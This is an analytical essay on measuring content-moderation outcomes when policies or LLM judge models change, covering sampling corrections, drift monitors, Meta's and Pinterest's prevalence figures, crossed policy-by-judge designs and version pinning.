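Overall agreement between the judge and the sample is a poor measure of how well the judge applies the amendment. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compared a language model's labels with human labels on 900 randomly chosen texts and found that 87.6 percent matched. The forum's amendment changes only 14,800 labels in a million, or about 1.5 percent, so a judge could get all of them wrong and still score far above 87.6 percent. *Modernizing Ground Truth* describes a test that uses 50 to 100 examples to justify replacing human annotators. A random sample of 100 posts from the forum's archive would contain only one or two whose labels the amendment changes.

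The forum can therefore sample some groups more heavily, such as posts that mention self-defence products, as long as it records each post's chance of selection. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) explains that one such method, design-based supervised learning, gives valid estimates even when the model's labels are badly biased, provided that those chances are known and never close to zero. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) makes the same point about this method and a related one, prediction-powered inference. The validity of both methods depends on how people drew the sample, not on assumptions about the model's mistakes.

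For a simple random sample, the correction is

corrected share = judge's share in the whole group + average of (human label − judge's label) in the sample

where a label is 1 for violating and 0 for allowed. Suppose the judge flags 3,000 of the 960,000 posts as new violations. In the sample of 6,000, people flag 30 and the judge flags 19. The difference of 11 posts corresponds to 1,760 in the whole group, so the corrected total is 4,760, close to the true 4,800.

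This corrects the count but not the labels, so the forum still doesn't know which posts the judge missed. It should not use the judge's labels for training until it has improved the prompt or the judge and repeated the check on a new sample.

One platform already applies a similar rule when it measures how much violating content users see. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a language model's labels must come within a set tolerance of the majority vote of three human reviewers before the platform launches a measurement. The platform repeats the check on fresh expert labels to catch changes in the policy, the content or the model.

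### Keeping old labels beside new ones

Relabelling should add a new label and keep the old one. If the forum removed a kitchen-knife advertisement in February and exempted kitchen knives in March, an archive that shows only "allowed" makes the removal look like a mistake. An auditor needs the February label, the policy version used and the clause cited.

Appeals need the same information, even if the platform applies its current rules to everything. After YouTube tightened its rules, a creator appealed against lost advertising on old videos, and support replied that the guidelines apply to all videos "regardless of when they were uploaded" (PC Gamer, *YouTube's new profanity rules are punishing creators retroactively, and they're furious*). Without the original label, neither side could show whether the videos complied when uploaded. Trend figures also need both the old and new labels, because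 a rise in violations after March could come from the wider ban or from a change in users' behaviour.

Posts labeled differently under the old and new policies are also valuable training data. SingGuard and PolicyShiftGuard had to construct examples that one policy allows and another prohibits. A forum that keeps both labels for the 14,800 posts whose labels changed gets such examples from its own amendment, and they concern exactly the distinction its judge has to learn.

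Policies sometimes return to an earlier version. In one of Lamaakal's experiments, the rules changed twice and then reverted to the original. The system that had kept its earlier records and model recovered to 90.6 percent accuracy, compared with 91.5 percent the first time. This took 146 seconds and required re-evaluating 12.6 percent of the archive. A system that retrained on everything took 998 seconds and reached only 84.8 percent, which is surprisingly low for a model with a complete set of correct labels.

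It also helps to record why each label changed. *Codex Mutabilis* (2026) describes a bird whose scientific name one taxonomy respelled without a note. Two decades later, two researchers argued in print that the original spelling had been correct, and some taxonomies have since gone back to it. A forum could add a one-line note to each changed label, giving the clause, the date and whether a person or an AI judge made the change. If the judge later turns out to have missed pepper spray, the team can use these notes to find every label it needs to check again.

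## How moderation systems drift when definitions of harm change

A forum that keeps its old labels beside the new ones can separate the effect of a wider ban from a change in what its users post. Outsiders rarely have such labels for a real platform. They have studies of a classifier's accuracy over time and the figures that platforms publish about violating content. A changed definition of harm can affect both, but so can other factors.

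### A German newspaper's comments, 2018 to 2020

Justen and colleagues studied 256,173 comments that readers sent to one of Germany's largest newspapers between November 2018 and June 2020. Professional community managers read every comment before publication and rejected 16,850, or about 6.6 percent.

The researchers trained two classifiers on word frequencies, a standard method at the time. The first learned only from comments written before November 2019, and the second from a sample of the whole period. Both judged the same later comments. The first had an F1 of 0.590, and the second 0.632. The gap grew from 0.04 in November 2019 to 0.10 in June 2020, when the first classifier's F1 was down to 0.473. Its F1 fell most sharply in March 2020. The word "corona" appeared 3,019 times in March and April, but the older training data did not contain it or most other pandemic vocabulary.

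In a second test, the researchers split the data into five blocks of four months, trained a classifier on each and tested it on the others. The classifiers' F1 fell by up to 0.31 on later blocks but little or not at all on earlier ones.

Justen and colleagues think drift is more likely to come from changes in language than from changes in rules, and their second test supports this more strongly than they note. If the community managers had adopted a new standard, a classifier trained on their later decisions would have applied it to the earlier comments and lost accuracy there too. New words don't have this effect, because a later classifier can still recognize the old ones. But the researchers did not compare the newspaper's moderation rules at the start and end of the period, so a rule change that coincided with the new pandemic vocabulary could have contributed to the March drop.

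### Can a monitor detect an amendment?

Losses like these have led researchers to build monitors that flag changes in content. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines several monitors that compare a recent batch of comments with a reference batch, and updates the classifier if any monitor crosses its threshold.

They tested it in two settings. In one, a classifier trained on older comments from the public Civil Comments dataset judged newer ones. In the other, a classifier trained on the Jigsaw dataset of toxic comments judged DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. The last column of the table, which is not from the study, shows what each monitor would do if a platform changed only its rule and kept a fixed-policy classifier.

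| What the monitor tracks | Threshold | Civil Comments | DynaHate | Moves when only the rule changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between character patterns in the text | 0.30 | 0.078 | 0.280 | No |
| Share of attacks on identity groups | 0.005 | +0.033 | No data | Only if annotators apply the new rule |
| Average identity-attack score | 0.01 | +0.031 | No data | Only if annotators apply the new rule |
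| Classifier's uncertainty | 0.03 | +0.007 | +0.219 | No |
| Average predicted probability of toxicity | 0.03 | −0.001 | +0.141 | No |
| Share of comments predicted toxic | Not given | −0.001 | +0.165 | No |
| Share of comments that are toxic but missed | 0.005 | +0.012 | +0.131 | Only with labels under the new rule |

In both cases, the monitors for missed toxic comments raised alerts while the text monitor stayed below its threshold. Xin and colleagues conclude that monitoring the overall mix of text is not enough. That seems right, although they chose the threshold of 0.30 themselves and DynaHate came close to it.

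After an alarm, DriftGuard retrains a small part of the model on 800 recent examples, most of them comments that the classifier is likely to get wrong. On DynaHate, this raised recall on toxic comments from 71.1 to 85.2 percent. Much of that gain probably comes from flagging more comments overall, both toxic and harmless. The class-averaged F1 hardly changed, and the published scores imply that the share of harmless comments flagged rose from about 63 to 71 percent. The updated model also received a new cutoff tuned on recent data, and the study did not test changing the cutoff alone. The study also reports that retraining on 800 random examples missed fewer toxic comments than DriftGuard did but had lower recall, which is impossible if both methods were tested on the same comments.

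A policy amendment is harder for drift monitors to detect than new slang, because it does not change what users post on the day it takes effect. With a fixed-policy classifier, only monitors that use labels can respond, and only after someone supplies labels under the new rule. Xin and colleagues suggest using delayed reviews or rough automatic signals in place of those labels in live use, and they note that their offline experiments did not cover policy changes.

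Even with fresh labels, DriftGuard would not raise an alarm for every amendment a classifier ignored. In the archive of 10,000 posts, the amendment banned 100 posts and permitted 300. A classifier that ignored it would miss the 100 banned posts, which would raise the last figure in the table by 0.01 and set off the alarm. In the archive of a million posts, missing the 4,800 newly banned pepper-spray posts would raise that figure by 0.0048, just under the threshold. Newly permitted posts never set off an alarm because none of the monitors tracks wrongful removals, so DriftGuard would not alert a platform that relaxed its rules but forgot to update its classifier.

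A policy-conditioned judge helps a little because its verdicts can change as soon as the policy text does, and monitoring the share of content it flags would detect that change. But that share would be steadiest if the judge ignored the amendment.

### Three causes of a changed figure

Platforms don't publish their classifiers' errors in this detail. The two most relevant figures from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, are "content actioned", the number of items it removed or otherwise acted on, and prevalence, the estimated share of all content views that showed violating content. To estimate prevalence, Meta samples views, and people label each sampled item as violating or not "according to our policies". Two people may label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements.

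These figures respond differently to a new rule, a change in enforcement effort and a change in users' behaviour.

| Figure | Narrower rule | Less enforcement | More abusive posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content actioned | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| Prevalence | Falls | Rises | Rises |

If a platform narrows its rule and enforces less at the same time, prevalence can stay flat while users see a good deal more abuse. Write v(rule, period) for the prevalence in a period as measured by a given rule. The published change is then

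v(new, after) − v(old, before) = [v(new, before) − v(old, before)] + [v(new, after) − v(new, before)]

A change in the published rate of violating content combines the effect of the rule change with the effect of everything else. Suppose that before an amendment, 10 of every 10,000 views showed violating content, and that the new rule allows the content in 4 of those 10. A year later, the platform again reports 10 in 10,000. The published rate hasn't changed, but under the new rule it has risen from 6 to 10, an increase of two thirds.

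The calculation requires v(new, before), the figure for the old content judged by the new rule. A platform does not publish this figure if it reports each period only under the rule in force at the time.

### Meta after January 2025

In January 2025 Meta rewrote its hate speech rules, which it now calls its Hateful Conduct policy, and also changed how it enforced many of its other rules. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), its automated systems would keep looking for illegal and severe violations but rely more on user reports for the rest. The company also raised the confidence its systems needed before removing content, switched off some that made too many mistakes, and in some cases required several layers of review.

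Removals fell immediately. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported 3.4 million actions against hateful content on Facebook in the first quarter, the fewest since 2018. The new definition and the weaker enforcement both lower that number, so it can't be used on its own to separate their effects. Meta's removals also fell in a range of other policy areas. Comparing the fall in hateful conduct removals with the fall in areas whose definitions stayed the same would give an estimate of how much the new definition contributed, but a very rough one, because Meta did not loosen enforcement equally everywhere.

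The prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025", a spokesman told AFP in The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). That prevalence covers only views of posts that break the new rules. A post that calls gay people mentally ill could count towards prevalence in December 2024 but not in February 2025, so the number of such posts could have risen, fallen or stayed the same while prevalence stayed flat.

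SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, argues that even the small increases in Meta's other figures may hide a larger rise in harm, because a system that filters less also detects fewer violations. This objection applies better to the "content actioned" metric than to prevalence, which is estimated from a sample of views that people label whether or not an automated system flagged them. The problem with Meta's prevalence figure for hateful conduct is that it depends on the definition the labellers apply.

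Violent and graphic content on Facebook is a useful comparison, since Meta attributes none of the changes in its prevalence to a new definition.

| Quarter | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of violating content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Higher again | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
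| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely reviewer training and new workflows |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The figure roughly tripled in eighteen months, and Meta's explanations include enforcement, user behaviour and measurement. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) explains that training reviewers "impacts how samples are labeled when measuring prevalence", so the training changed the measurement. The quarter before, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) had attributed an apparent increase in nudity on Instagram to better measurement and added that views of such content had not actually increased. Nudity on Instagram appeared to rise again at the end of 2025, from 0.06–0.07 to 0.09–0.11 percent, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) again gives training as the reason.

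These explanations all come from Meta, and outsiders can't check them. They are plausible, and some are unflattering, such as the admission that its effort to reduce mistakes let more violent content through. But if better training can raise a prevalence figure by about half without any change in what people see, the quarterly figures are a poor test of whether a rewritten rule made hate more common.

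The claims about mistakes need similar care. Meta estimated that one or two in ten removals in December 2024 may have been wrong, and by mid-2025 it reported cutting enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75 percent. Fewer removals mean fewer wrong removals even if the error rate stays the same. Worldwide, Meta put the share of correct removals in the third quarter of 2025 at more than 90 percent on Facebook and 87 percent on Instagram. That is a much smaller improvement on the December estimate, if the two are comparable. A narrower rule also changes what counts as a mistake, because removing a post that only the old rule banned was correct in December and is wrong now.

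In March 2026 Meta announced that it was also using AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), covering the first half of the year, credits language models with closing enforcement gaps and so reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent. The report's key takeaways do not mention AI in the measurement. If a language model now labels the samples too, part of that fall could come from the change in labelling. Readers would need human and model labels for the same sample to find out.

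### Figures that Meta restated

Meta has sometimes recalculated past figures after changing a rule. In the third quarter of 2020, it decided that "cruel and insensitive" content would no longer count as hate speech. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024) records that the company then adjusted its figures for the three preceding quarters, including the amount of content it acted on, the share it found before users reported it, appeals and restored posts. Later that year, it clarified its rules on certain nude images and restored some posts it had removed, which changed a restoration figure it had already published.

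These corrections are the closest thing to v(new, before) that Meta has published. They work because Meta records what it removed and why, so it can move a removed post out of the hate speech count. Like the forum's records of weapon sales, Meta's records don't help when a rule widens. The 2020 correction also leaves out prevalence, and correcting that would have required someone to review the sampled views again.

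In February 2021, Meta revised its figure for the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook in the third quarter of 2020 from 0.05–0.06 percent to about 0.07 percent. That correction is as large as the rise in the prevalence of bullying that Meta reported for early 2025, from 0.06–0.07 to 0.07–0.08 percent.

Meta's integrity reports for 2025 don't give the 2024 figures for hateful conduct under the new definition, although Meta acknowledged in *Getting better at measurement* (2022) that changes to its policies, processes or methods "inherently change the metrics calculations themselves".

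### Independent counts

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, collected nearly 8 million comments on the Facebook posts of 100 members of the US House of Representatives, 50 from each party. The comments came from the six months before and after Meta's changes. To try to measure both periods by the same standard, the group used an AI system to pick out comments that were likely to violate Meta's current policies, according to WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*.

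| Likely violation | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 |

The same rules apply to both columns, so the change of definition can't directly explain the rise. This is the best available evidence that something other than the rule changed, but it doesn't show whether that was enforcement or behaviour. The researchers could collect only comments that were still on the site, so if Meta removed more abuse in 2024, there was less left to count. The later months were also the first of a new presidency, when people may have written more comments of every kind, which would also raise the number of violating comments.

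The AI judge is another source of doubt. Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, with an accuracy of about 79 percent after manual checks. That figure probably describes a selected sample, because if it applied to all the comments, the system would have misjudged some 1.7 million of them, many times the roughly 100,000 it flagged. Constant errors would matter little for a fourfold rise. It would matter more if the judge had trouble with the relaxed rules, as the experiments described earlier suggest many judges do. If it kept flagging insults that Meta now allows, some of the 30,000 hateful comments would not be violations by Meta's definition.

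That could reconcile the study with Meta's reply that prevalence did not increase, but both may also be right as they stand. Meta measures the share of all views across most of Facebook, while CCDH counted comments aimed at 100 politicians, who attract far more abuse than most people and account for very few of those views.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, ran a smaller study of comments to the 30 Jewish members of Congress. JNS's *Spike in Jew-hatred towards Jewish lawmakers due to new Meta policy* reports that antisemitic comments rose by 500 percent from an average of 6.5 a day. An advantage of counting antisemitic comments is that the count doesn't depend on what Meta's rules allow. But with so few comments, a single news event could account for much of the rise.

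Another ADL test measures enforcement alone. Early in 2026, its researchers reported 253 accounts and posts to Instagram, which removed 7 percent of them, according to Israel National News. Because the researchers chose the items themselves, changes in what other users post could not affect the result. Repeating the test every few months with similar items would measure enforcement effort well. A single round shows only the level in early 2026, not the change since 2024, and ADL, not Meta, decided that the items broke the rules.

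### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest has a system that could supply the missing term. In Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, the company's engineers describe how they estimate prevalence every day from a sample that a language model labels. Let Cⱼ be the number of views that item j received that day, and let Yⱼ be 1 if the item violates the policy in force that day and 0 if not. Prevalence is

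θ = Σ CⱼYⱼ ÷ Σ Cⱼ

Violations are rare, so a plain random sample would contain few of them. Pinterest therefore draws items with a probability pⱼ that rises with their views and with a risk score from its enforcement models. The estimate from the sampled items i corrects for this:

estimated θ = Σ (CᵢYᵢ ÷ pᵢ) ÷ Σ (Cᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

If one item is nine times as likely to enter the sample as another with the same number of views, each appearance of it counts for a ninth as much. In production, this method put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample as drawing by views alone. The risk scores affect the estimate's precision but don't bias it.

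This weighting is useful after an amendment, when the enforcement models and their risk scores still reflect the old rule. Newly banned posts will have low scores and rarely enter the sample, but each one that does will carry a large weight. The estimate becomes noisier but doesn't drift towards the old rule, provided the labels are correct.

Pinterest is the platform mentioned earlier that tests its language model against human labels before it launches a metric, and again on fresh expert labels afterwards. People also label a random part of each day's sample. Dobi and colleagues report that the model's accuracy came within about 3.2 percent of human reviewers' and its F1 within about 0.5 percent. As with the forum's pepper-spray sample, small error rates can still distort the total. If the model catches a share r of violations and wrongly flags a share f of harmless content, a standard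 correction is

corrected θ = (measured θ − f) ÷ (r − f)

Suppose 10 in 10,000 views show violations, and a model catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other views. It would flag about 19 in 10,000 views, nearly twice the true figure. Pinterest prefers to monitor these two rates over time and leave its main metric uncorrected. A policy amendment can change both rates overnight. For example, if the model keeps flagging posts that the amendment now permits, its false positive rate rises.

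The system alerts someone when the weekly average moves by more than a set amount, and it can reliably detect changes of about 5 to 6.5 percent of the usual level. The amendment in the earlier example, which removed 4 of 10 violating views from the count, would trigger an alert even if nothing on the site had changed. An amendment that affected 2 percent of violating views would probably go undetected. Dobi and colleagues say that day-to-day movement often comes less from sampling error than from how the model or reviewers interpret the policy and from shifts in topic, so a larger sample alone wouldn't identify the cause.

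To handle policy changes, Pinterest stores the version of the policy, prompt and model with each day's labels, along with the sampled items and their weights. It also relabels old samples from time to time "for comparability". In the notation used for Meta, relabelling a sample from before an amendment under the new policy gives v(new, before). The old weights remain valid because an item's chance of selection did not depend on its verdict. In the example, the relabelled figure would be 6 in 10,000, and the company could report that the rule lowered the figure by 4 in 10,000 and other causes raised it by the same amount. If the judge missed half the verdicts that should have changed, the relabelled figure would be 8 and the company would understate the rule's effect by half, so people should also check a sample of the relabelled items.

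Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence levels confidential, and the paper includes no before-and-after series for a real amendment, so it describes this part of the system without showing results. Testing it would not be expensive, since four weeks of old samples at 50,000 labels a day come to 1.4 million labels, and Pinterest's system already processes more than a million items daily.

Relabelling still can't separate the effects of enforcement from those of user behaviour, because prevalence counts only the violating content that people saw. To do that, a platform would also have to sample posts as users submit them, before any removal, and judge them under the same fixed rule. A higher rate of violations among submitted posts would suggest that user behaviour had changed. If that rate stayed the same while prevalence rose, the more likely cause would be weaker enforcement or a recommendation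 system that had begun showing violating posts to more people.

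## When the judge model changes: version shifts and pinning

A policy revision often coincides with a change of judge model, sometimes because the company that hosts the old model is about to shut it down. Version records like Pinterest's would show that both had changed, but not how much each change had affected the figures.

Changing the judge makes scores hard to interpret even when the policy stays the same. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) call this problem "evaluator-replacement ambiguity" in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. A score may change because the new judge is more capable, because it has different biases, or because the software reads its answers differently. They studied two upgrade paths, one from a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters to one with 32 billion, and the other through successive releases of MiniMax's M2. In 18 tests comparing consecutive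 judges, only two differences were statistically reliable, both between the Qwen3 versions with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. The accuracy of successive MiniMax releases never differed by more than 2.2 points. That does not make them interchangeable, since two judges with equal accuracy can make different mistakes.

### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied how scores move when a newer version of a model replaces an older one. They describe version v of a judge as a function that gives item x the score

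s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v)

Here z(x) lists the judge's assessments of the item on several criteria, w_v holds the weight of each criterion, and b_v is a constant. The function g_v turns the total into a score on the judge's scale, and a higher total never gives a lower score. A new version can change b, w or g.

Suppose a forum's judge rates posts for abuse from 0 to 10 based on insults and threats. If only b changes, every total moves by the same amount and the posts keep their order. If w changes so that threats count for more, a veiled threat may move above a string of insults that used to outrank it. Two posts with the same old score can then get different new scores, so no table can convert old scores to new ones. If g flattens, nearly every post gets a 6.

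| Failure | What changes | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | The constant b | Scores shift, but the order holds | Calibrate: fit a conversion from old scores to new ones |
| Order | The weights w | Items trade places | Rescore the old items with the new judge |
| Resolution | The slope of g | Most items get the same score | Withhold the new judge, or change its prompt and test again |

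Nobody can observe z or w, so the researchers classify a replacement by its observable signs. The formula also simplifies by using the same z for both versions, though they may read an item differently. When Zhang and Yang compared the judges' written reasons, the newer version often cited different defects as well as giving a different score.

### Three replacements on one pool of proposals

Zhang and Yang tested the common assumption that newer judges are harsher. They took three pairs of models with downloadable weights and fixed the exact files, so the models could not change during the experiment. They preregistered each stage, locking the prompts, tests and analysis code before the judges produced any output for it. Each judge scored research proposals derived from machine learning conference submissions, for which human reviewers had identified defects.

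Of the 348 proposals, 48 served as anchors, a small set for checking a judge. Twelve were clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary. The table gives shifts in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread. The separation column gives the gap between clean and flawed anchors, also in SD.

| Replacement | Shift on anchors | Shift on other proposals | Separation, old to new | Top 30% replaced |
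|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 to 3.92 | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 | 59% |

The change between the Qwen versions is mainly a shift in baseline towards leniency, which is enough to refute the assumption. The researchers also gave both versions the same facts about each proposal, in case the newer one had more information, but the gap hardly changed.

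Gemma's average score shifted only slightly between versions, but its ranking of the proposals changed. The new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 SD more lenient on the highest third. This looks like an improvement, because the new version's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness scores, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. A change in ranking is a reason to rescore old items, but it doesn't by itself show which judge is better.

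Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score. Its written reasons were specific to each proposal, and when the researchers asked it only to list defects, it listed more for the flawed anchors than for the clean ones. It was therefore processing the proposals but failing to turn its assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in scores, and the same model's scores did not collapse on 48 pieces of code. A forum that tests a new judge with its old policy prompt therefore can't assume that the judge will work with the amended one.

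The 59 percent turnover in Mistral's top 30 percent is less reliable than the 93 percent. Picking proposals at random would replace 70 percent of that group, and with 86 percent of pairs tied, the tie-breaking rule determines most of the selection. When Zhang and Yang scored the pool a second time, their figures imply a turnover of about 34 percent for Mistral and 52 percent for Gemma. Some of that is also variation between runs, since the old version of Mistral replaced 38 percent of its top group when it scored the same proposals again. Subtracting the average turnover between runs of the same version leaves 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

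All of these scores rate the quality of research proposals. The study did not test policy verdicts, which are usually yes or no. The three failures should still matter for a judge that returns a probability and compares it with a cutoff. A change of origin would change how many posts are flagged, a change of order would change which posts are flagged, and a collapse would put nearly all posts on the same side of the cutoff.

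### An audit with about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose a check that a team can run before a new judge scores anything important. The team makes about 200 calls on stratified anchors, a set that deliberately includes clean and flawed items, to answer three questions in order.

1. Can the new judge still tell items apart? If more than half its scores are identical, or the separation between clean and flawed anchors is below 0.30 SD, the team should not deploy it.
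2. Has the order changed by more than jitter would explain? Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, with 1 for identical rankings. If τ between the versions is lower than τ between two runs of either version, the team should rescore the old items or keep the old judge.
3. How often do the versions fall on opposite sides of the cutoff? Above 10 percent, the team should calibrate.

The researchers chose these thresholds after seeing some of their data, so they tested them on two new pairs of models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and the two versions disagreed on 12.5 percent of accept-or-reject decisions, so the thresholds called for calibration. On 220 other proposals, the shift was 0.73 SD and the versions disagreed on 32.7 percent of decisions, which calibration cut to 19.1 percent. Calibration helped, but the audit had badly underestimated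 both the shift and the disagreement. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 0.42 SD more lenient than V4 Flash, and the thresholds again called for calibration.

Taken literally, the second question would send far more judges to rescoring than Zhang and Yang do. Qwen's two versions agree at τ = 0.61, while each agrees with its own rerun at about 0.7. Under this rule, that pair should be rescored, even though Zhang and Yang use it to show that calibration works. The GPT pair also fails on the anchors, where the two versions agree at 0.85 and the reruns at 0.89 and 0.92. For a forum, rescoring is probably the better default, since running an AI judge over old posts again is a small burden compared with the harm of acting on a bad conversion.

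Audits of this kind depend on the anchors' labels. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses human-labelled anchors to tell whether a judge or the system it evaluates has drifted, and notes that the method assumes the labels remain valid. A policy amendment deliberately changes the standard behind the labels, so disagreement with the old anchors no longer shows that the judge has drifted. The forum should relabel its anchors under the new policy before it tests the new judge, or it will mistake compliance with the amendment for drift.

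### Verdicts from two versions of a safety judge

There is less evidence on actual safety verdicts, but it is more reassuring. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. Across 4,324 items, the two versions agreed on 98.2 to 99.3 percent of verdicts, depending on the dataset, and the rerun cost 14 cents.

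The upgrade did not correct the judge's main weakness. Of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, the old version confidently passed 30 and the new one 29. Neither version confidently flagged a harmless response in that set. A team that upgrades to fix a known weakness needs to test whether the new version fixes it.

Lee and colleagues trust Jev's verdict only when its confidence reaches a cutoff of 0.93, and a stronger judge can decide the rest. Choosing the cutoff again for the new version would have lowered it to 0.86 because of one or two items out of 100. They therefore choose a new cutoff only if fewer than 95 percent of the confident verdicts are still correct. This is a sensible way to avoid mistaking noise for a change in the judge.

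The amendment on weapon sales changed the correct label of about 1.5 percent of the forum's million posts. A disagreement of 0.7 to 1.8 percent is of similar size, though some of it may be jitter. Even a mild upgrade can therefore flip as many verdicts as the amendment requires.

Switching to another company's model is a much larger change. Weng and colleagues gave several small judge models the same trajectories and policy, and pairs of judges agreed 63 to 88 percent of the time. The judges would probably disagree less on ordinary forum posts.

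### Crossing two policies with two judges

To separate the effects of a new policy and a new judge, a team can run every combination of the two on the same posts. Statisticians call this a crossed design. Suppose the forum takes 10,000 posts and gets these violation rates:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Old policy** | 12.0% | 13.5% |
| **New policy** | 10.0% | 10.5% |

The forum's users experience only the first and last of these, a fall from 12.0 to 10.5 percent. The other two cells come from test runs that affect nobody. All four cells use the same posts, so users' behaviour can't explain any of the differences.

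With the old judge, the new policy lowers the rate by 2.0 points. Under the old policy, the new judge raises it by 1.5 points. Those two effects add up to −0.5, but the actual change is −1.5. The remaining −1.0 is the interaction, the part that appears only when both change:

interaction = 10.5 − 10.0 − 13.5 + 12.0 = −1.0

The amendment lowers the rate by 2.0 points with the old judge and by 3.0 with the new one. A team that changed the policy first would attribute −2.0 points to the policy and +0.5 to the judge. A team that changed the judge first would attribute +1.5 to the judge and −3.0 to the policy. Both accounts are correct, so the forum should report all four rates instead of a single split of the total.

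The interaction of −1.0 amounts to a net 100 posts and can have at least two causes. The new judge may apply the amendment to posts on which the old judge missed the required flip. Both judges would then flag these posts under the old policy, but only the old judge would flag them under the new one. Alternatively, the new judge may flag more knife advertisements under the old policy than the old judge did, and the amendment may exempt exactly those. The new judge alone would then flag these posts under the old policy, and neither judge would under the new one. Only the first pattern is evidence that the new judge follows amendments better. The forum has four verdicts for each post, so it can count both patterns and then have people check a sample.

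The design needs many posts because the interaction combines the noise of four rates. If each cell has the 1.25 percent jitter from the earlier archive, random flips alone give the interaction a standard error of about 0.16 points on 10,000 posts. On 500 posts the standard error is about 0.7 points, and a 1-point effect would be hard to distinguish from noise. Running each cell more than once reduces the error and measures each judge's jitter.

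Since errors can cancel out in these rates, the forum still needs a sample with labels under both policies to calculate each judge's flip recall and precision. (Whether the new judge is good enough to release is a question for regression suites, and what the upgrade does to published comparisons is a separate problem.)

### What a pinned verdict records

A crossed design requires the forum to run its old judge exactly as it ran before. The forum can do this with version pinning, which means recording everything that produced a verdict and holding it fixed until the forum decides to change something.

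| What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The policy text and its hash | Someone edits a clause without changing the version number |
| The whole prompt, including worked examples | An example from the old policy stays in, or someone reorders the clauses |
| The dated model snapshot, or the hash of the downloaded weights | The host moves a general model name to a newer model |
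| Settings, such as temperature, reasoning effort and the limit on output length | The judge runs out of space before it gives a verdict |
| The parser, its fallback rule and the raw output | A formatting error counts as a verdict |
| The number of runs and the rule for combining them | Someone compares a single verdict with an old majority verdict |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text. Changing even a comma produces a different hash, so the forum can compare hashes to check that two verdicts used the same policy. The hash does not contain the policy, so the forum has to store the text as well. The forum should keep the hash and the version number out of the prompt, because metadata there can flip verdicts.

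If a new judge writes out longer reasoning than the old one, the same output limit may cut off more of its verdicts. When Qwen 3.5 reviewed code for Zhang and Yang, 29 of its 144 answers hit the limit and stopped short.

The parser, which extracts the verdict from the judge's text, is easy to overlook. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better. When the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 was paired with a stronger model, accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict. But the software recorded "A" whenever it could not read a first-round answer, and it did not save the raw text or log the failures. Some of the improvement may therefore come from replacing wrong default answers, and the researchers acknowledge this and decline to credit the debate. If a moderation judge's parser defaults to "allowed", a policy revision that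 makes the judge's answers longer or changes their format could appear to reduce violations.

### The limits of pinning

Pinning works best with a model whose weights the forum can download, such as gpt-oss-safeguard. With a hosted model, the forum relies on the provider to keep the model unchanged. OpenAI describes snapshots as a way to keep a model's performance and behaviour consistent, but Zhang and Yang point out that a provider can change how it serves a model without changing the snapshot's name. They therefore treat their GPT results as descriptive and exclude them from the main tests.

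Snapshots also expire. OpenAI has scheduled the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 to shut down on December 11, 2026, sixteen months after the date in its name. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three for specialised variants, but previews may get only two weeks. It also reserves the right to move faster for safety or legal reasons. In practice the notice can be shorter than six months. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that its GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o snapshots would shut down on January 14, 2027.

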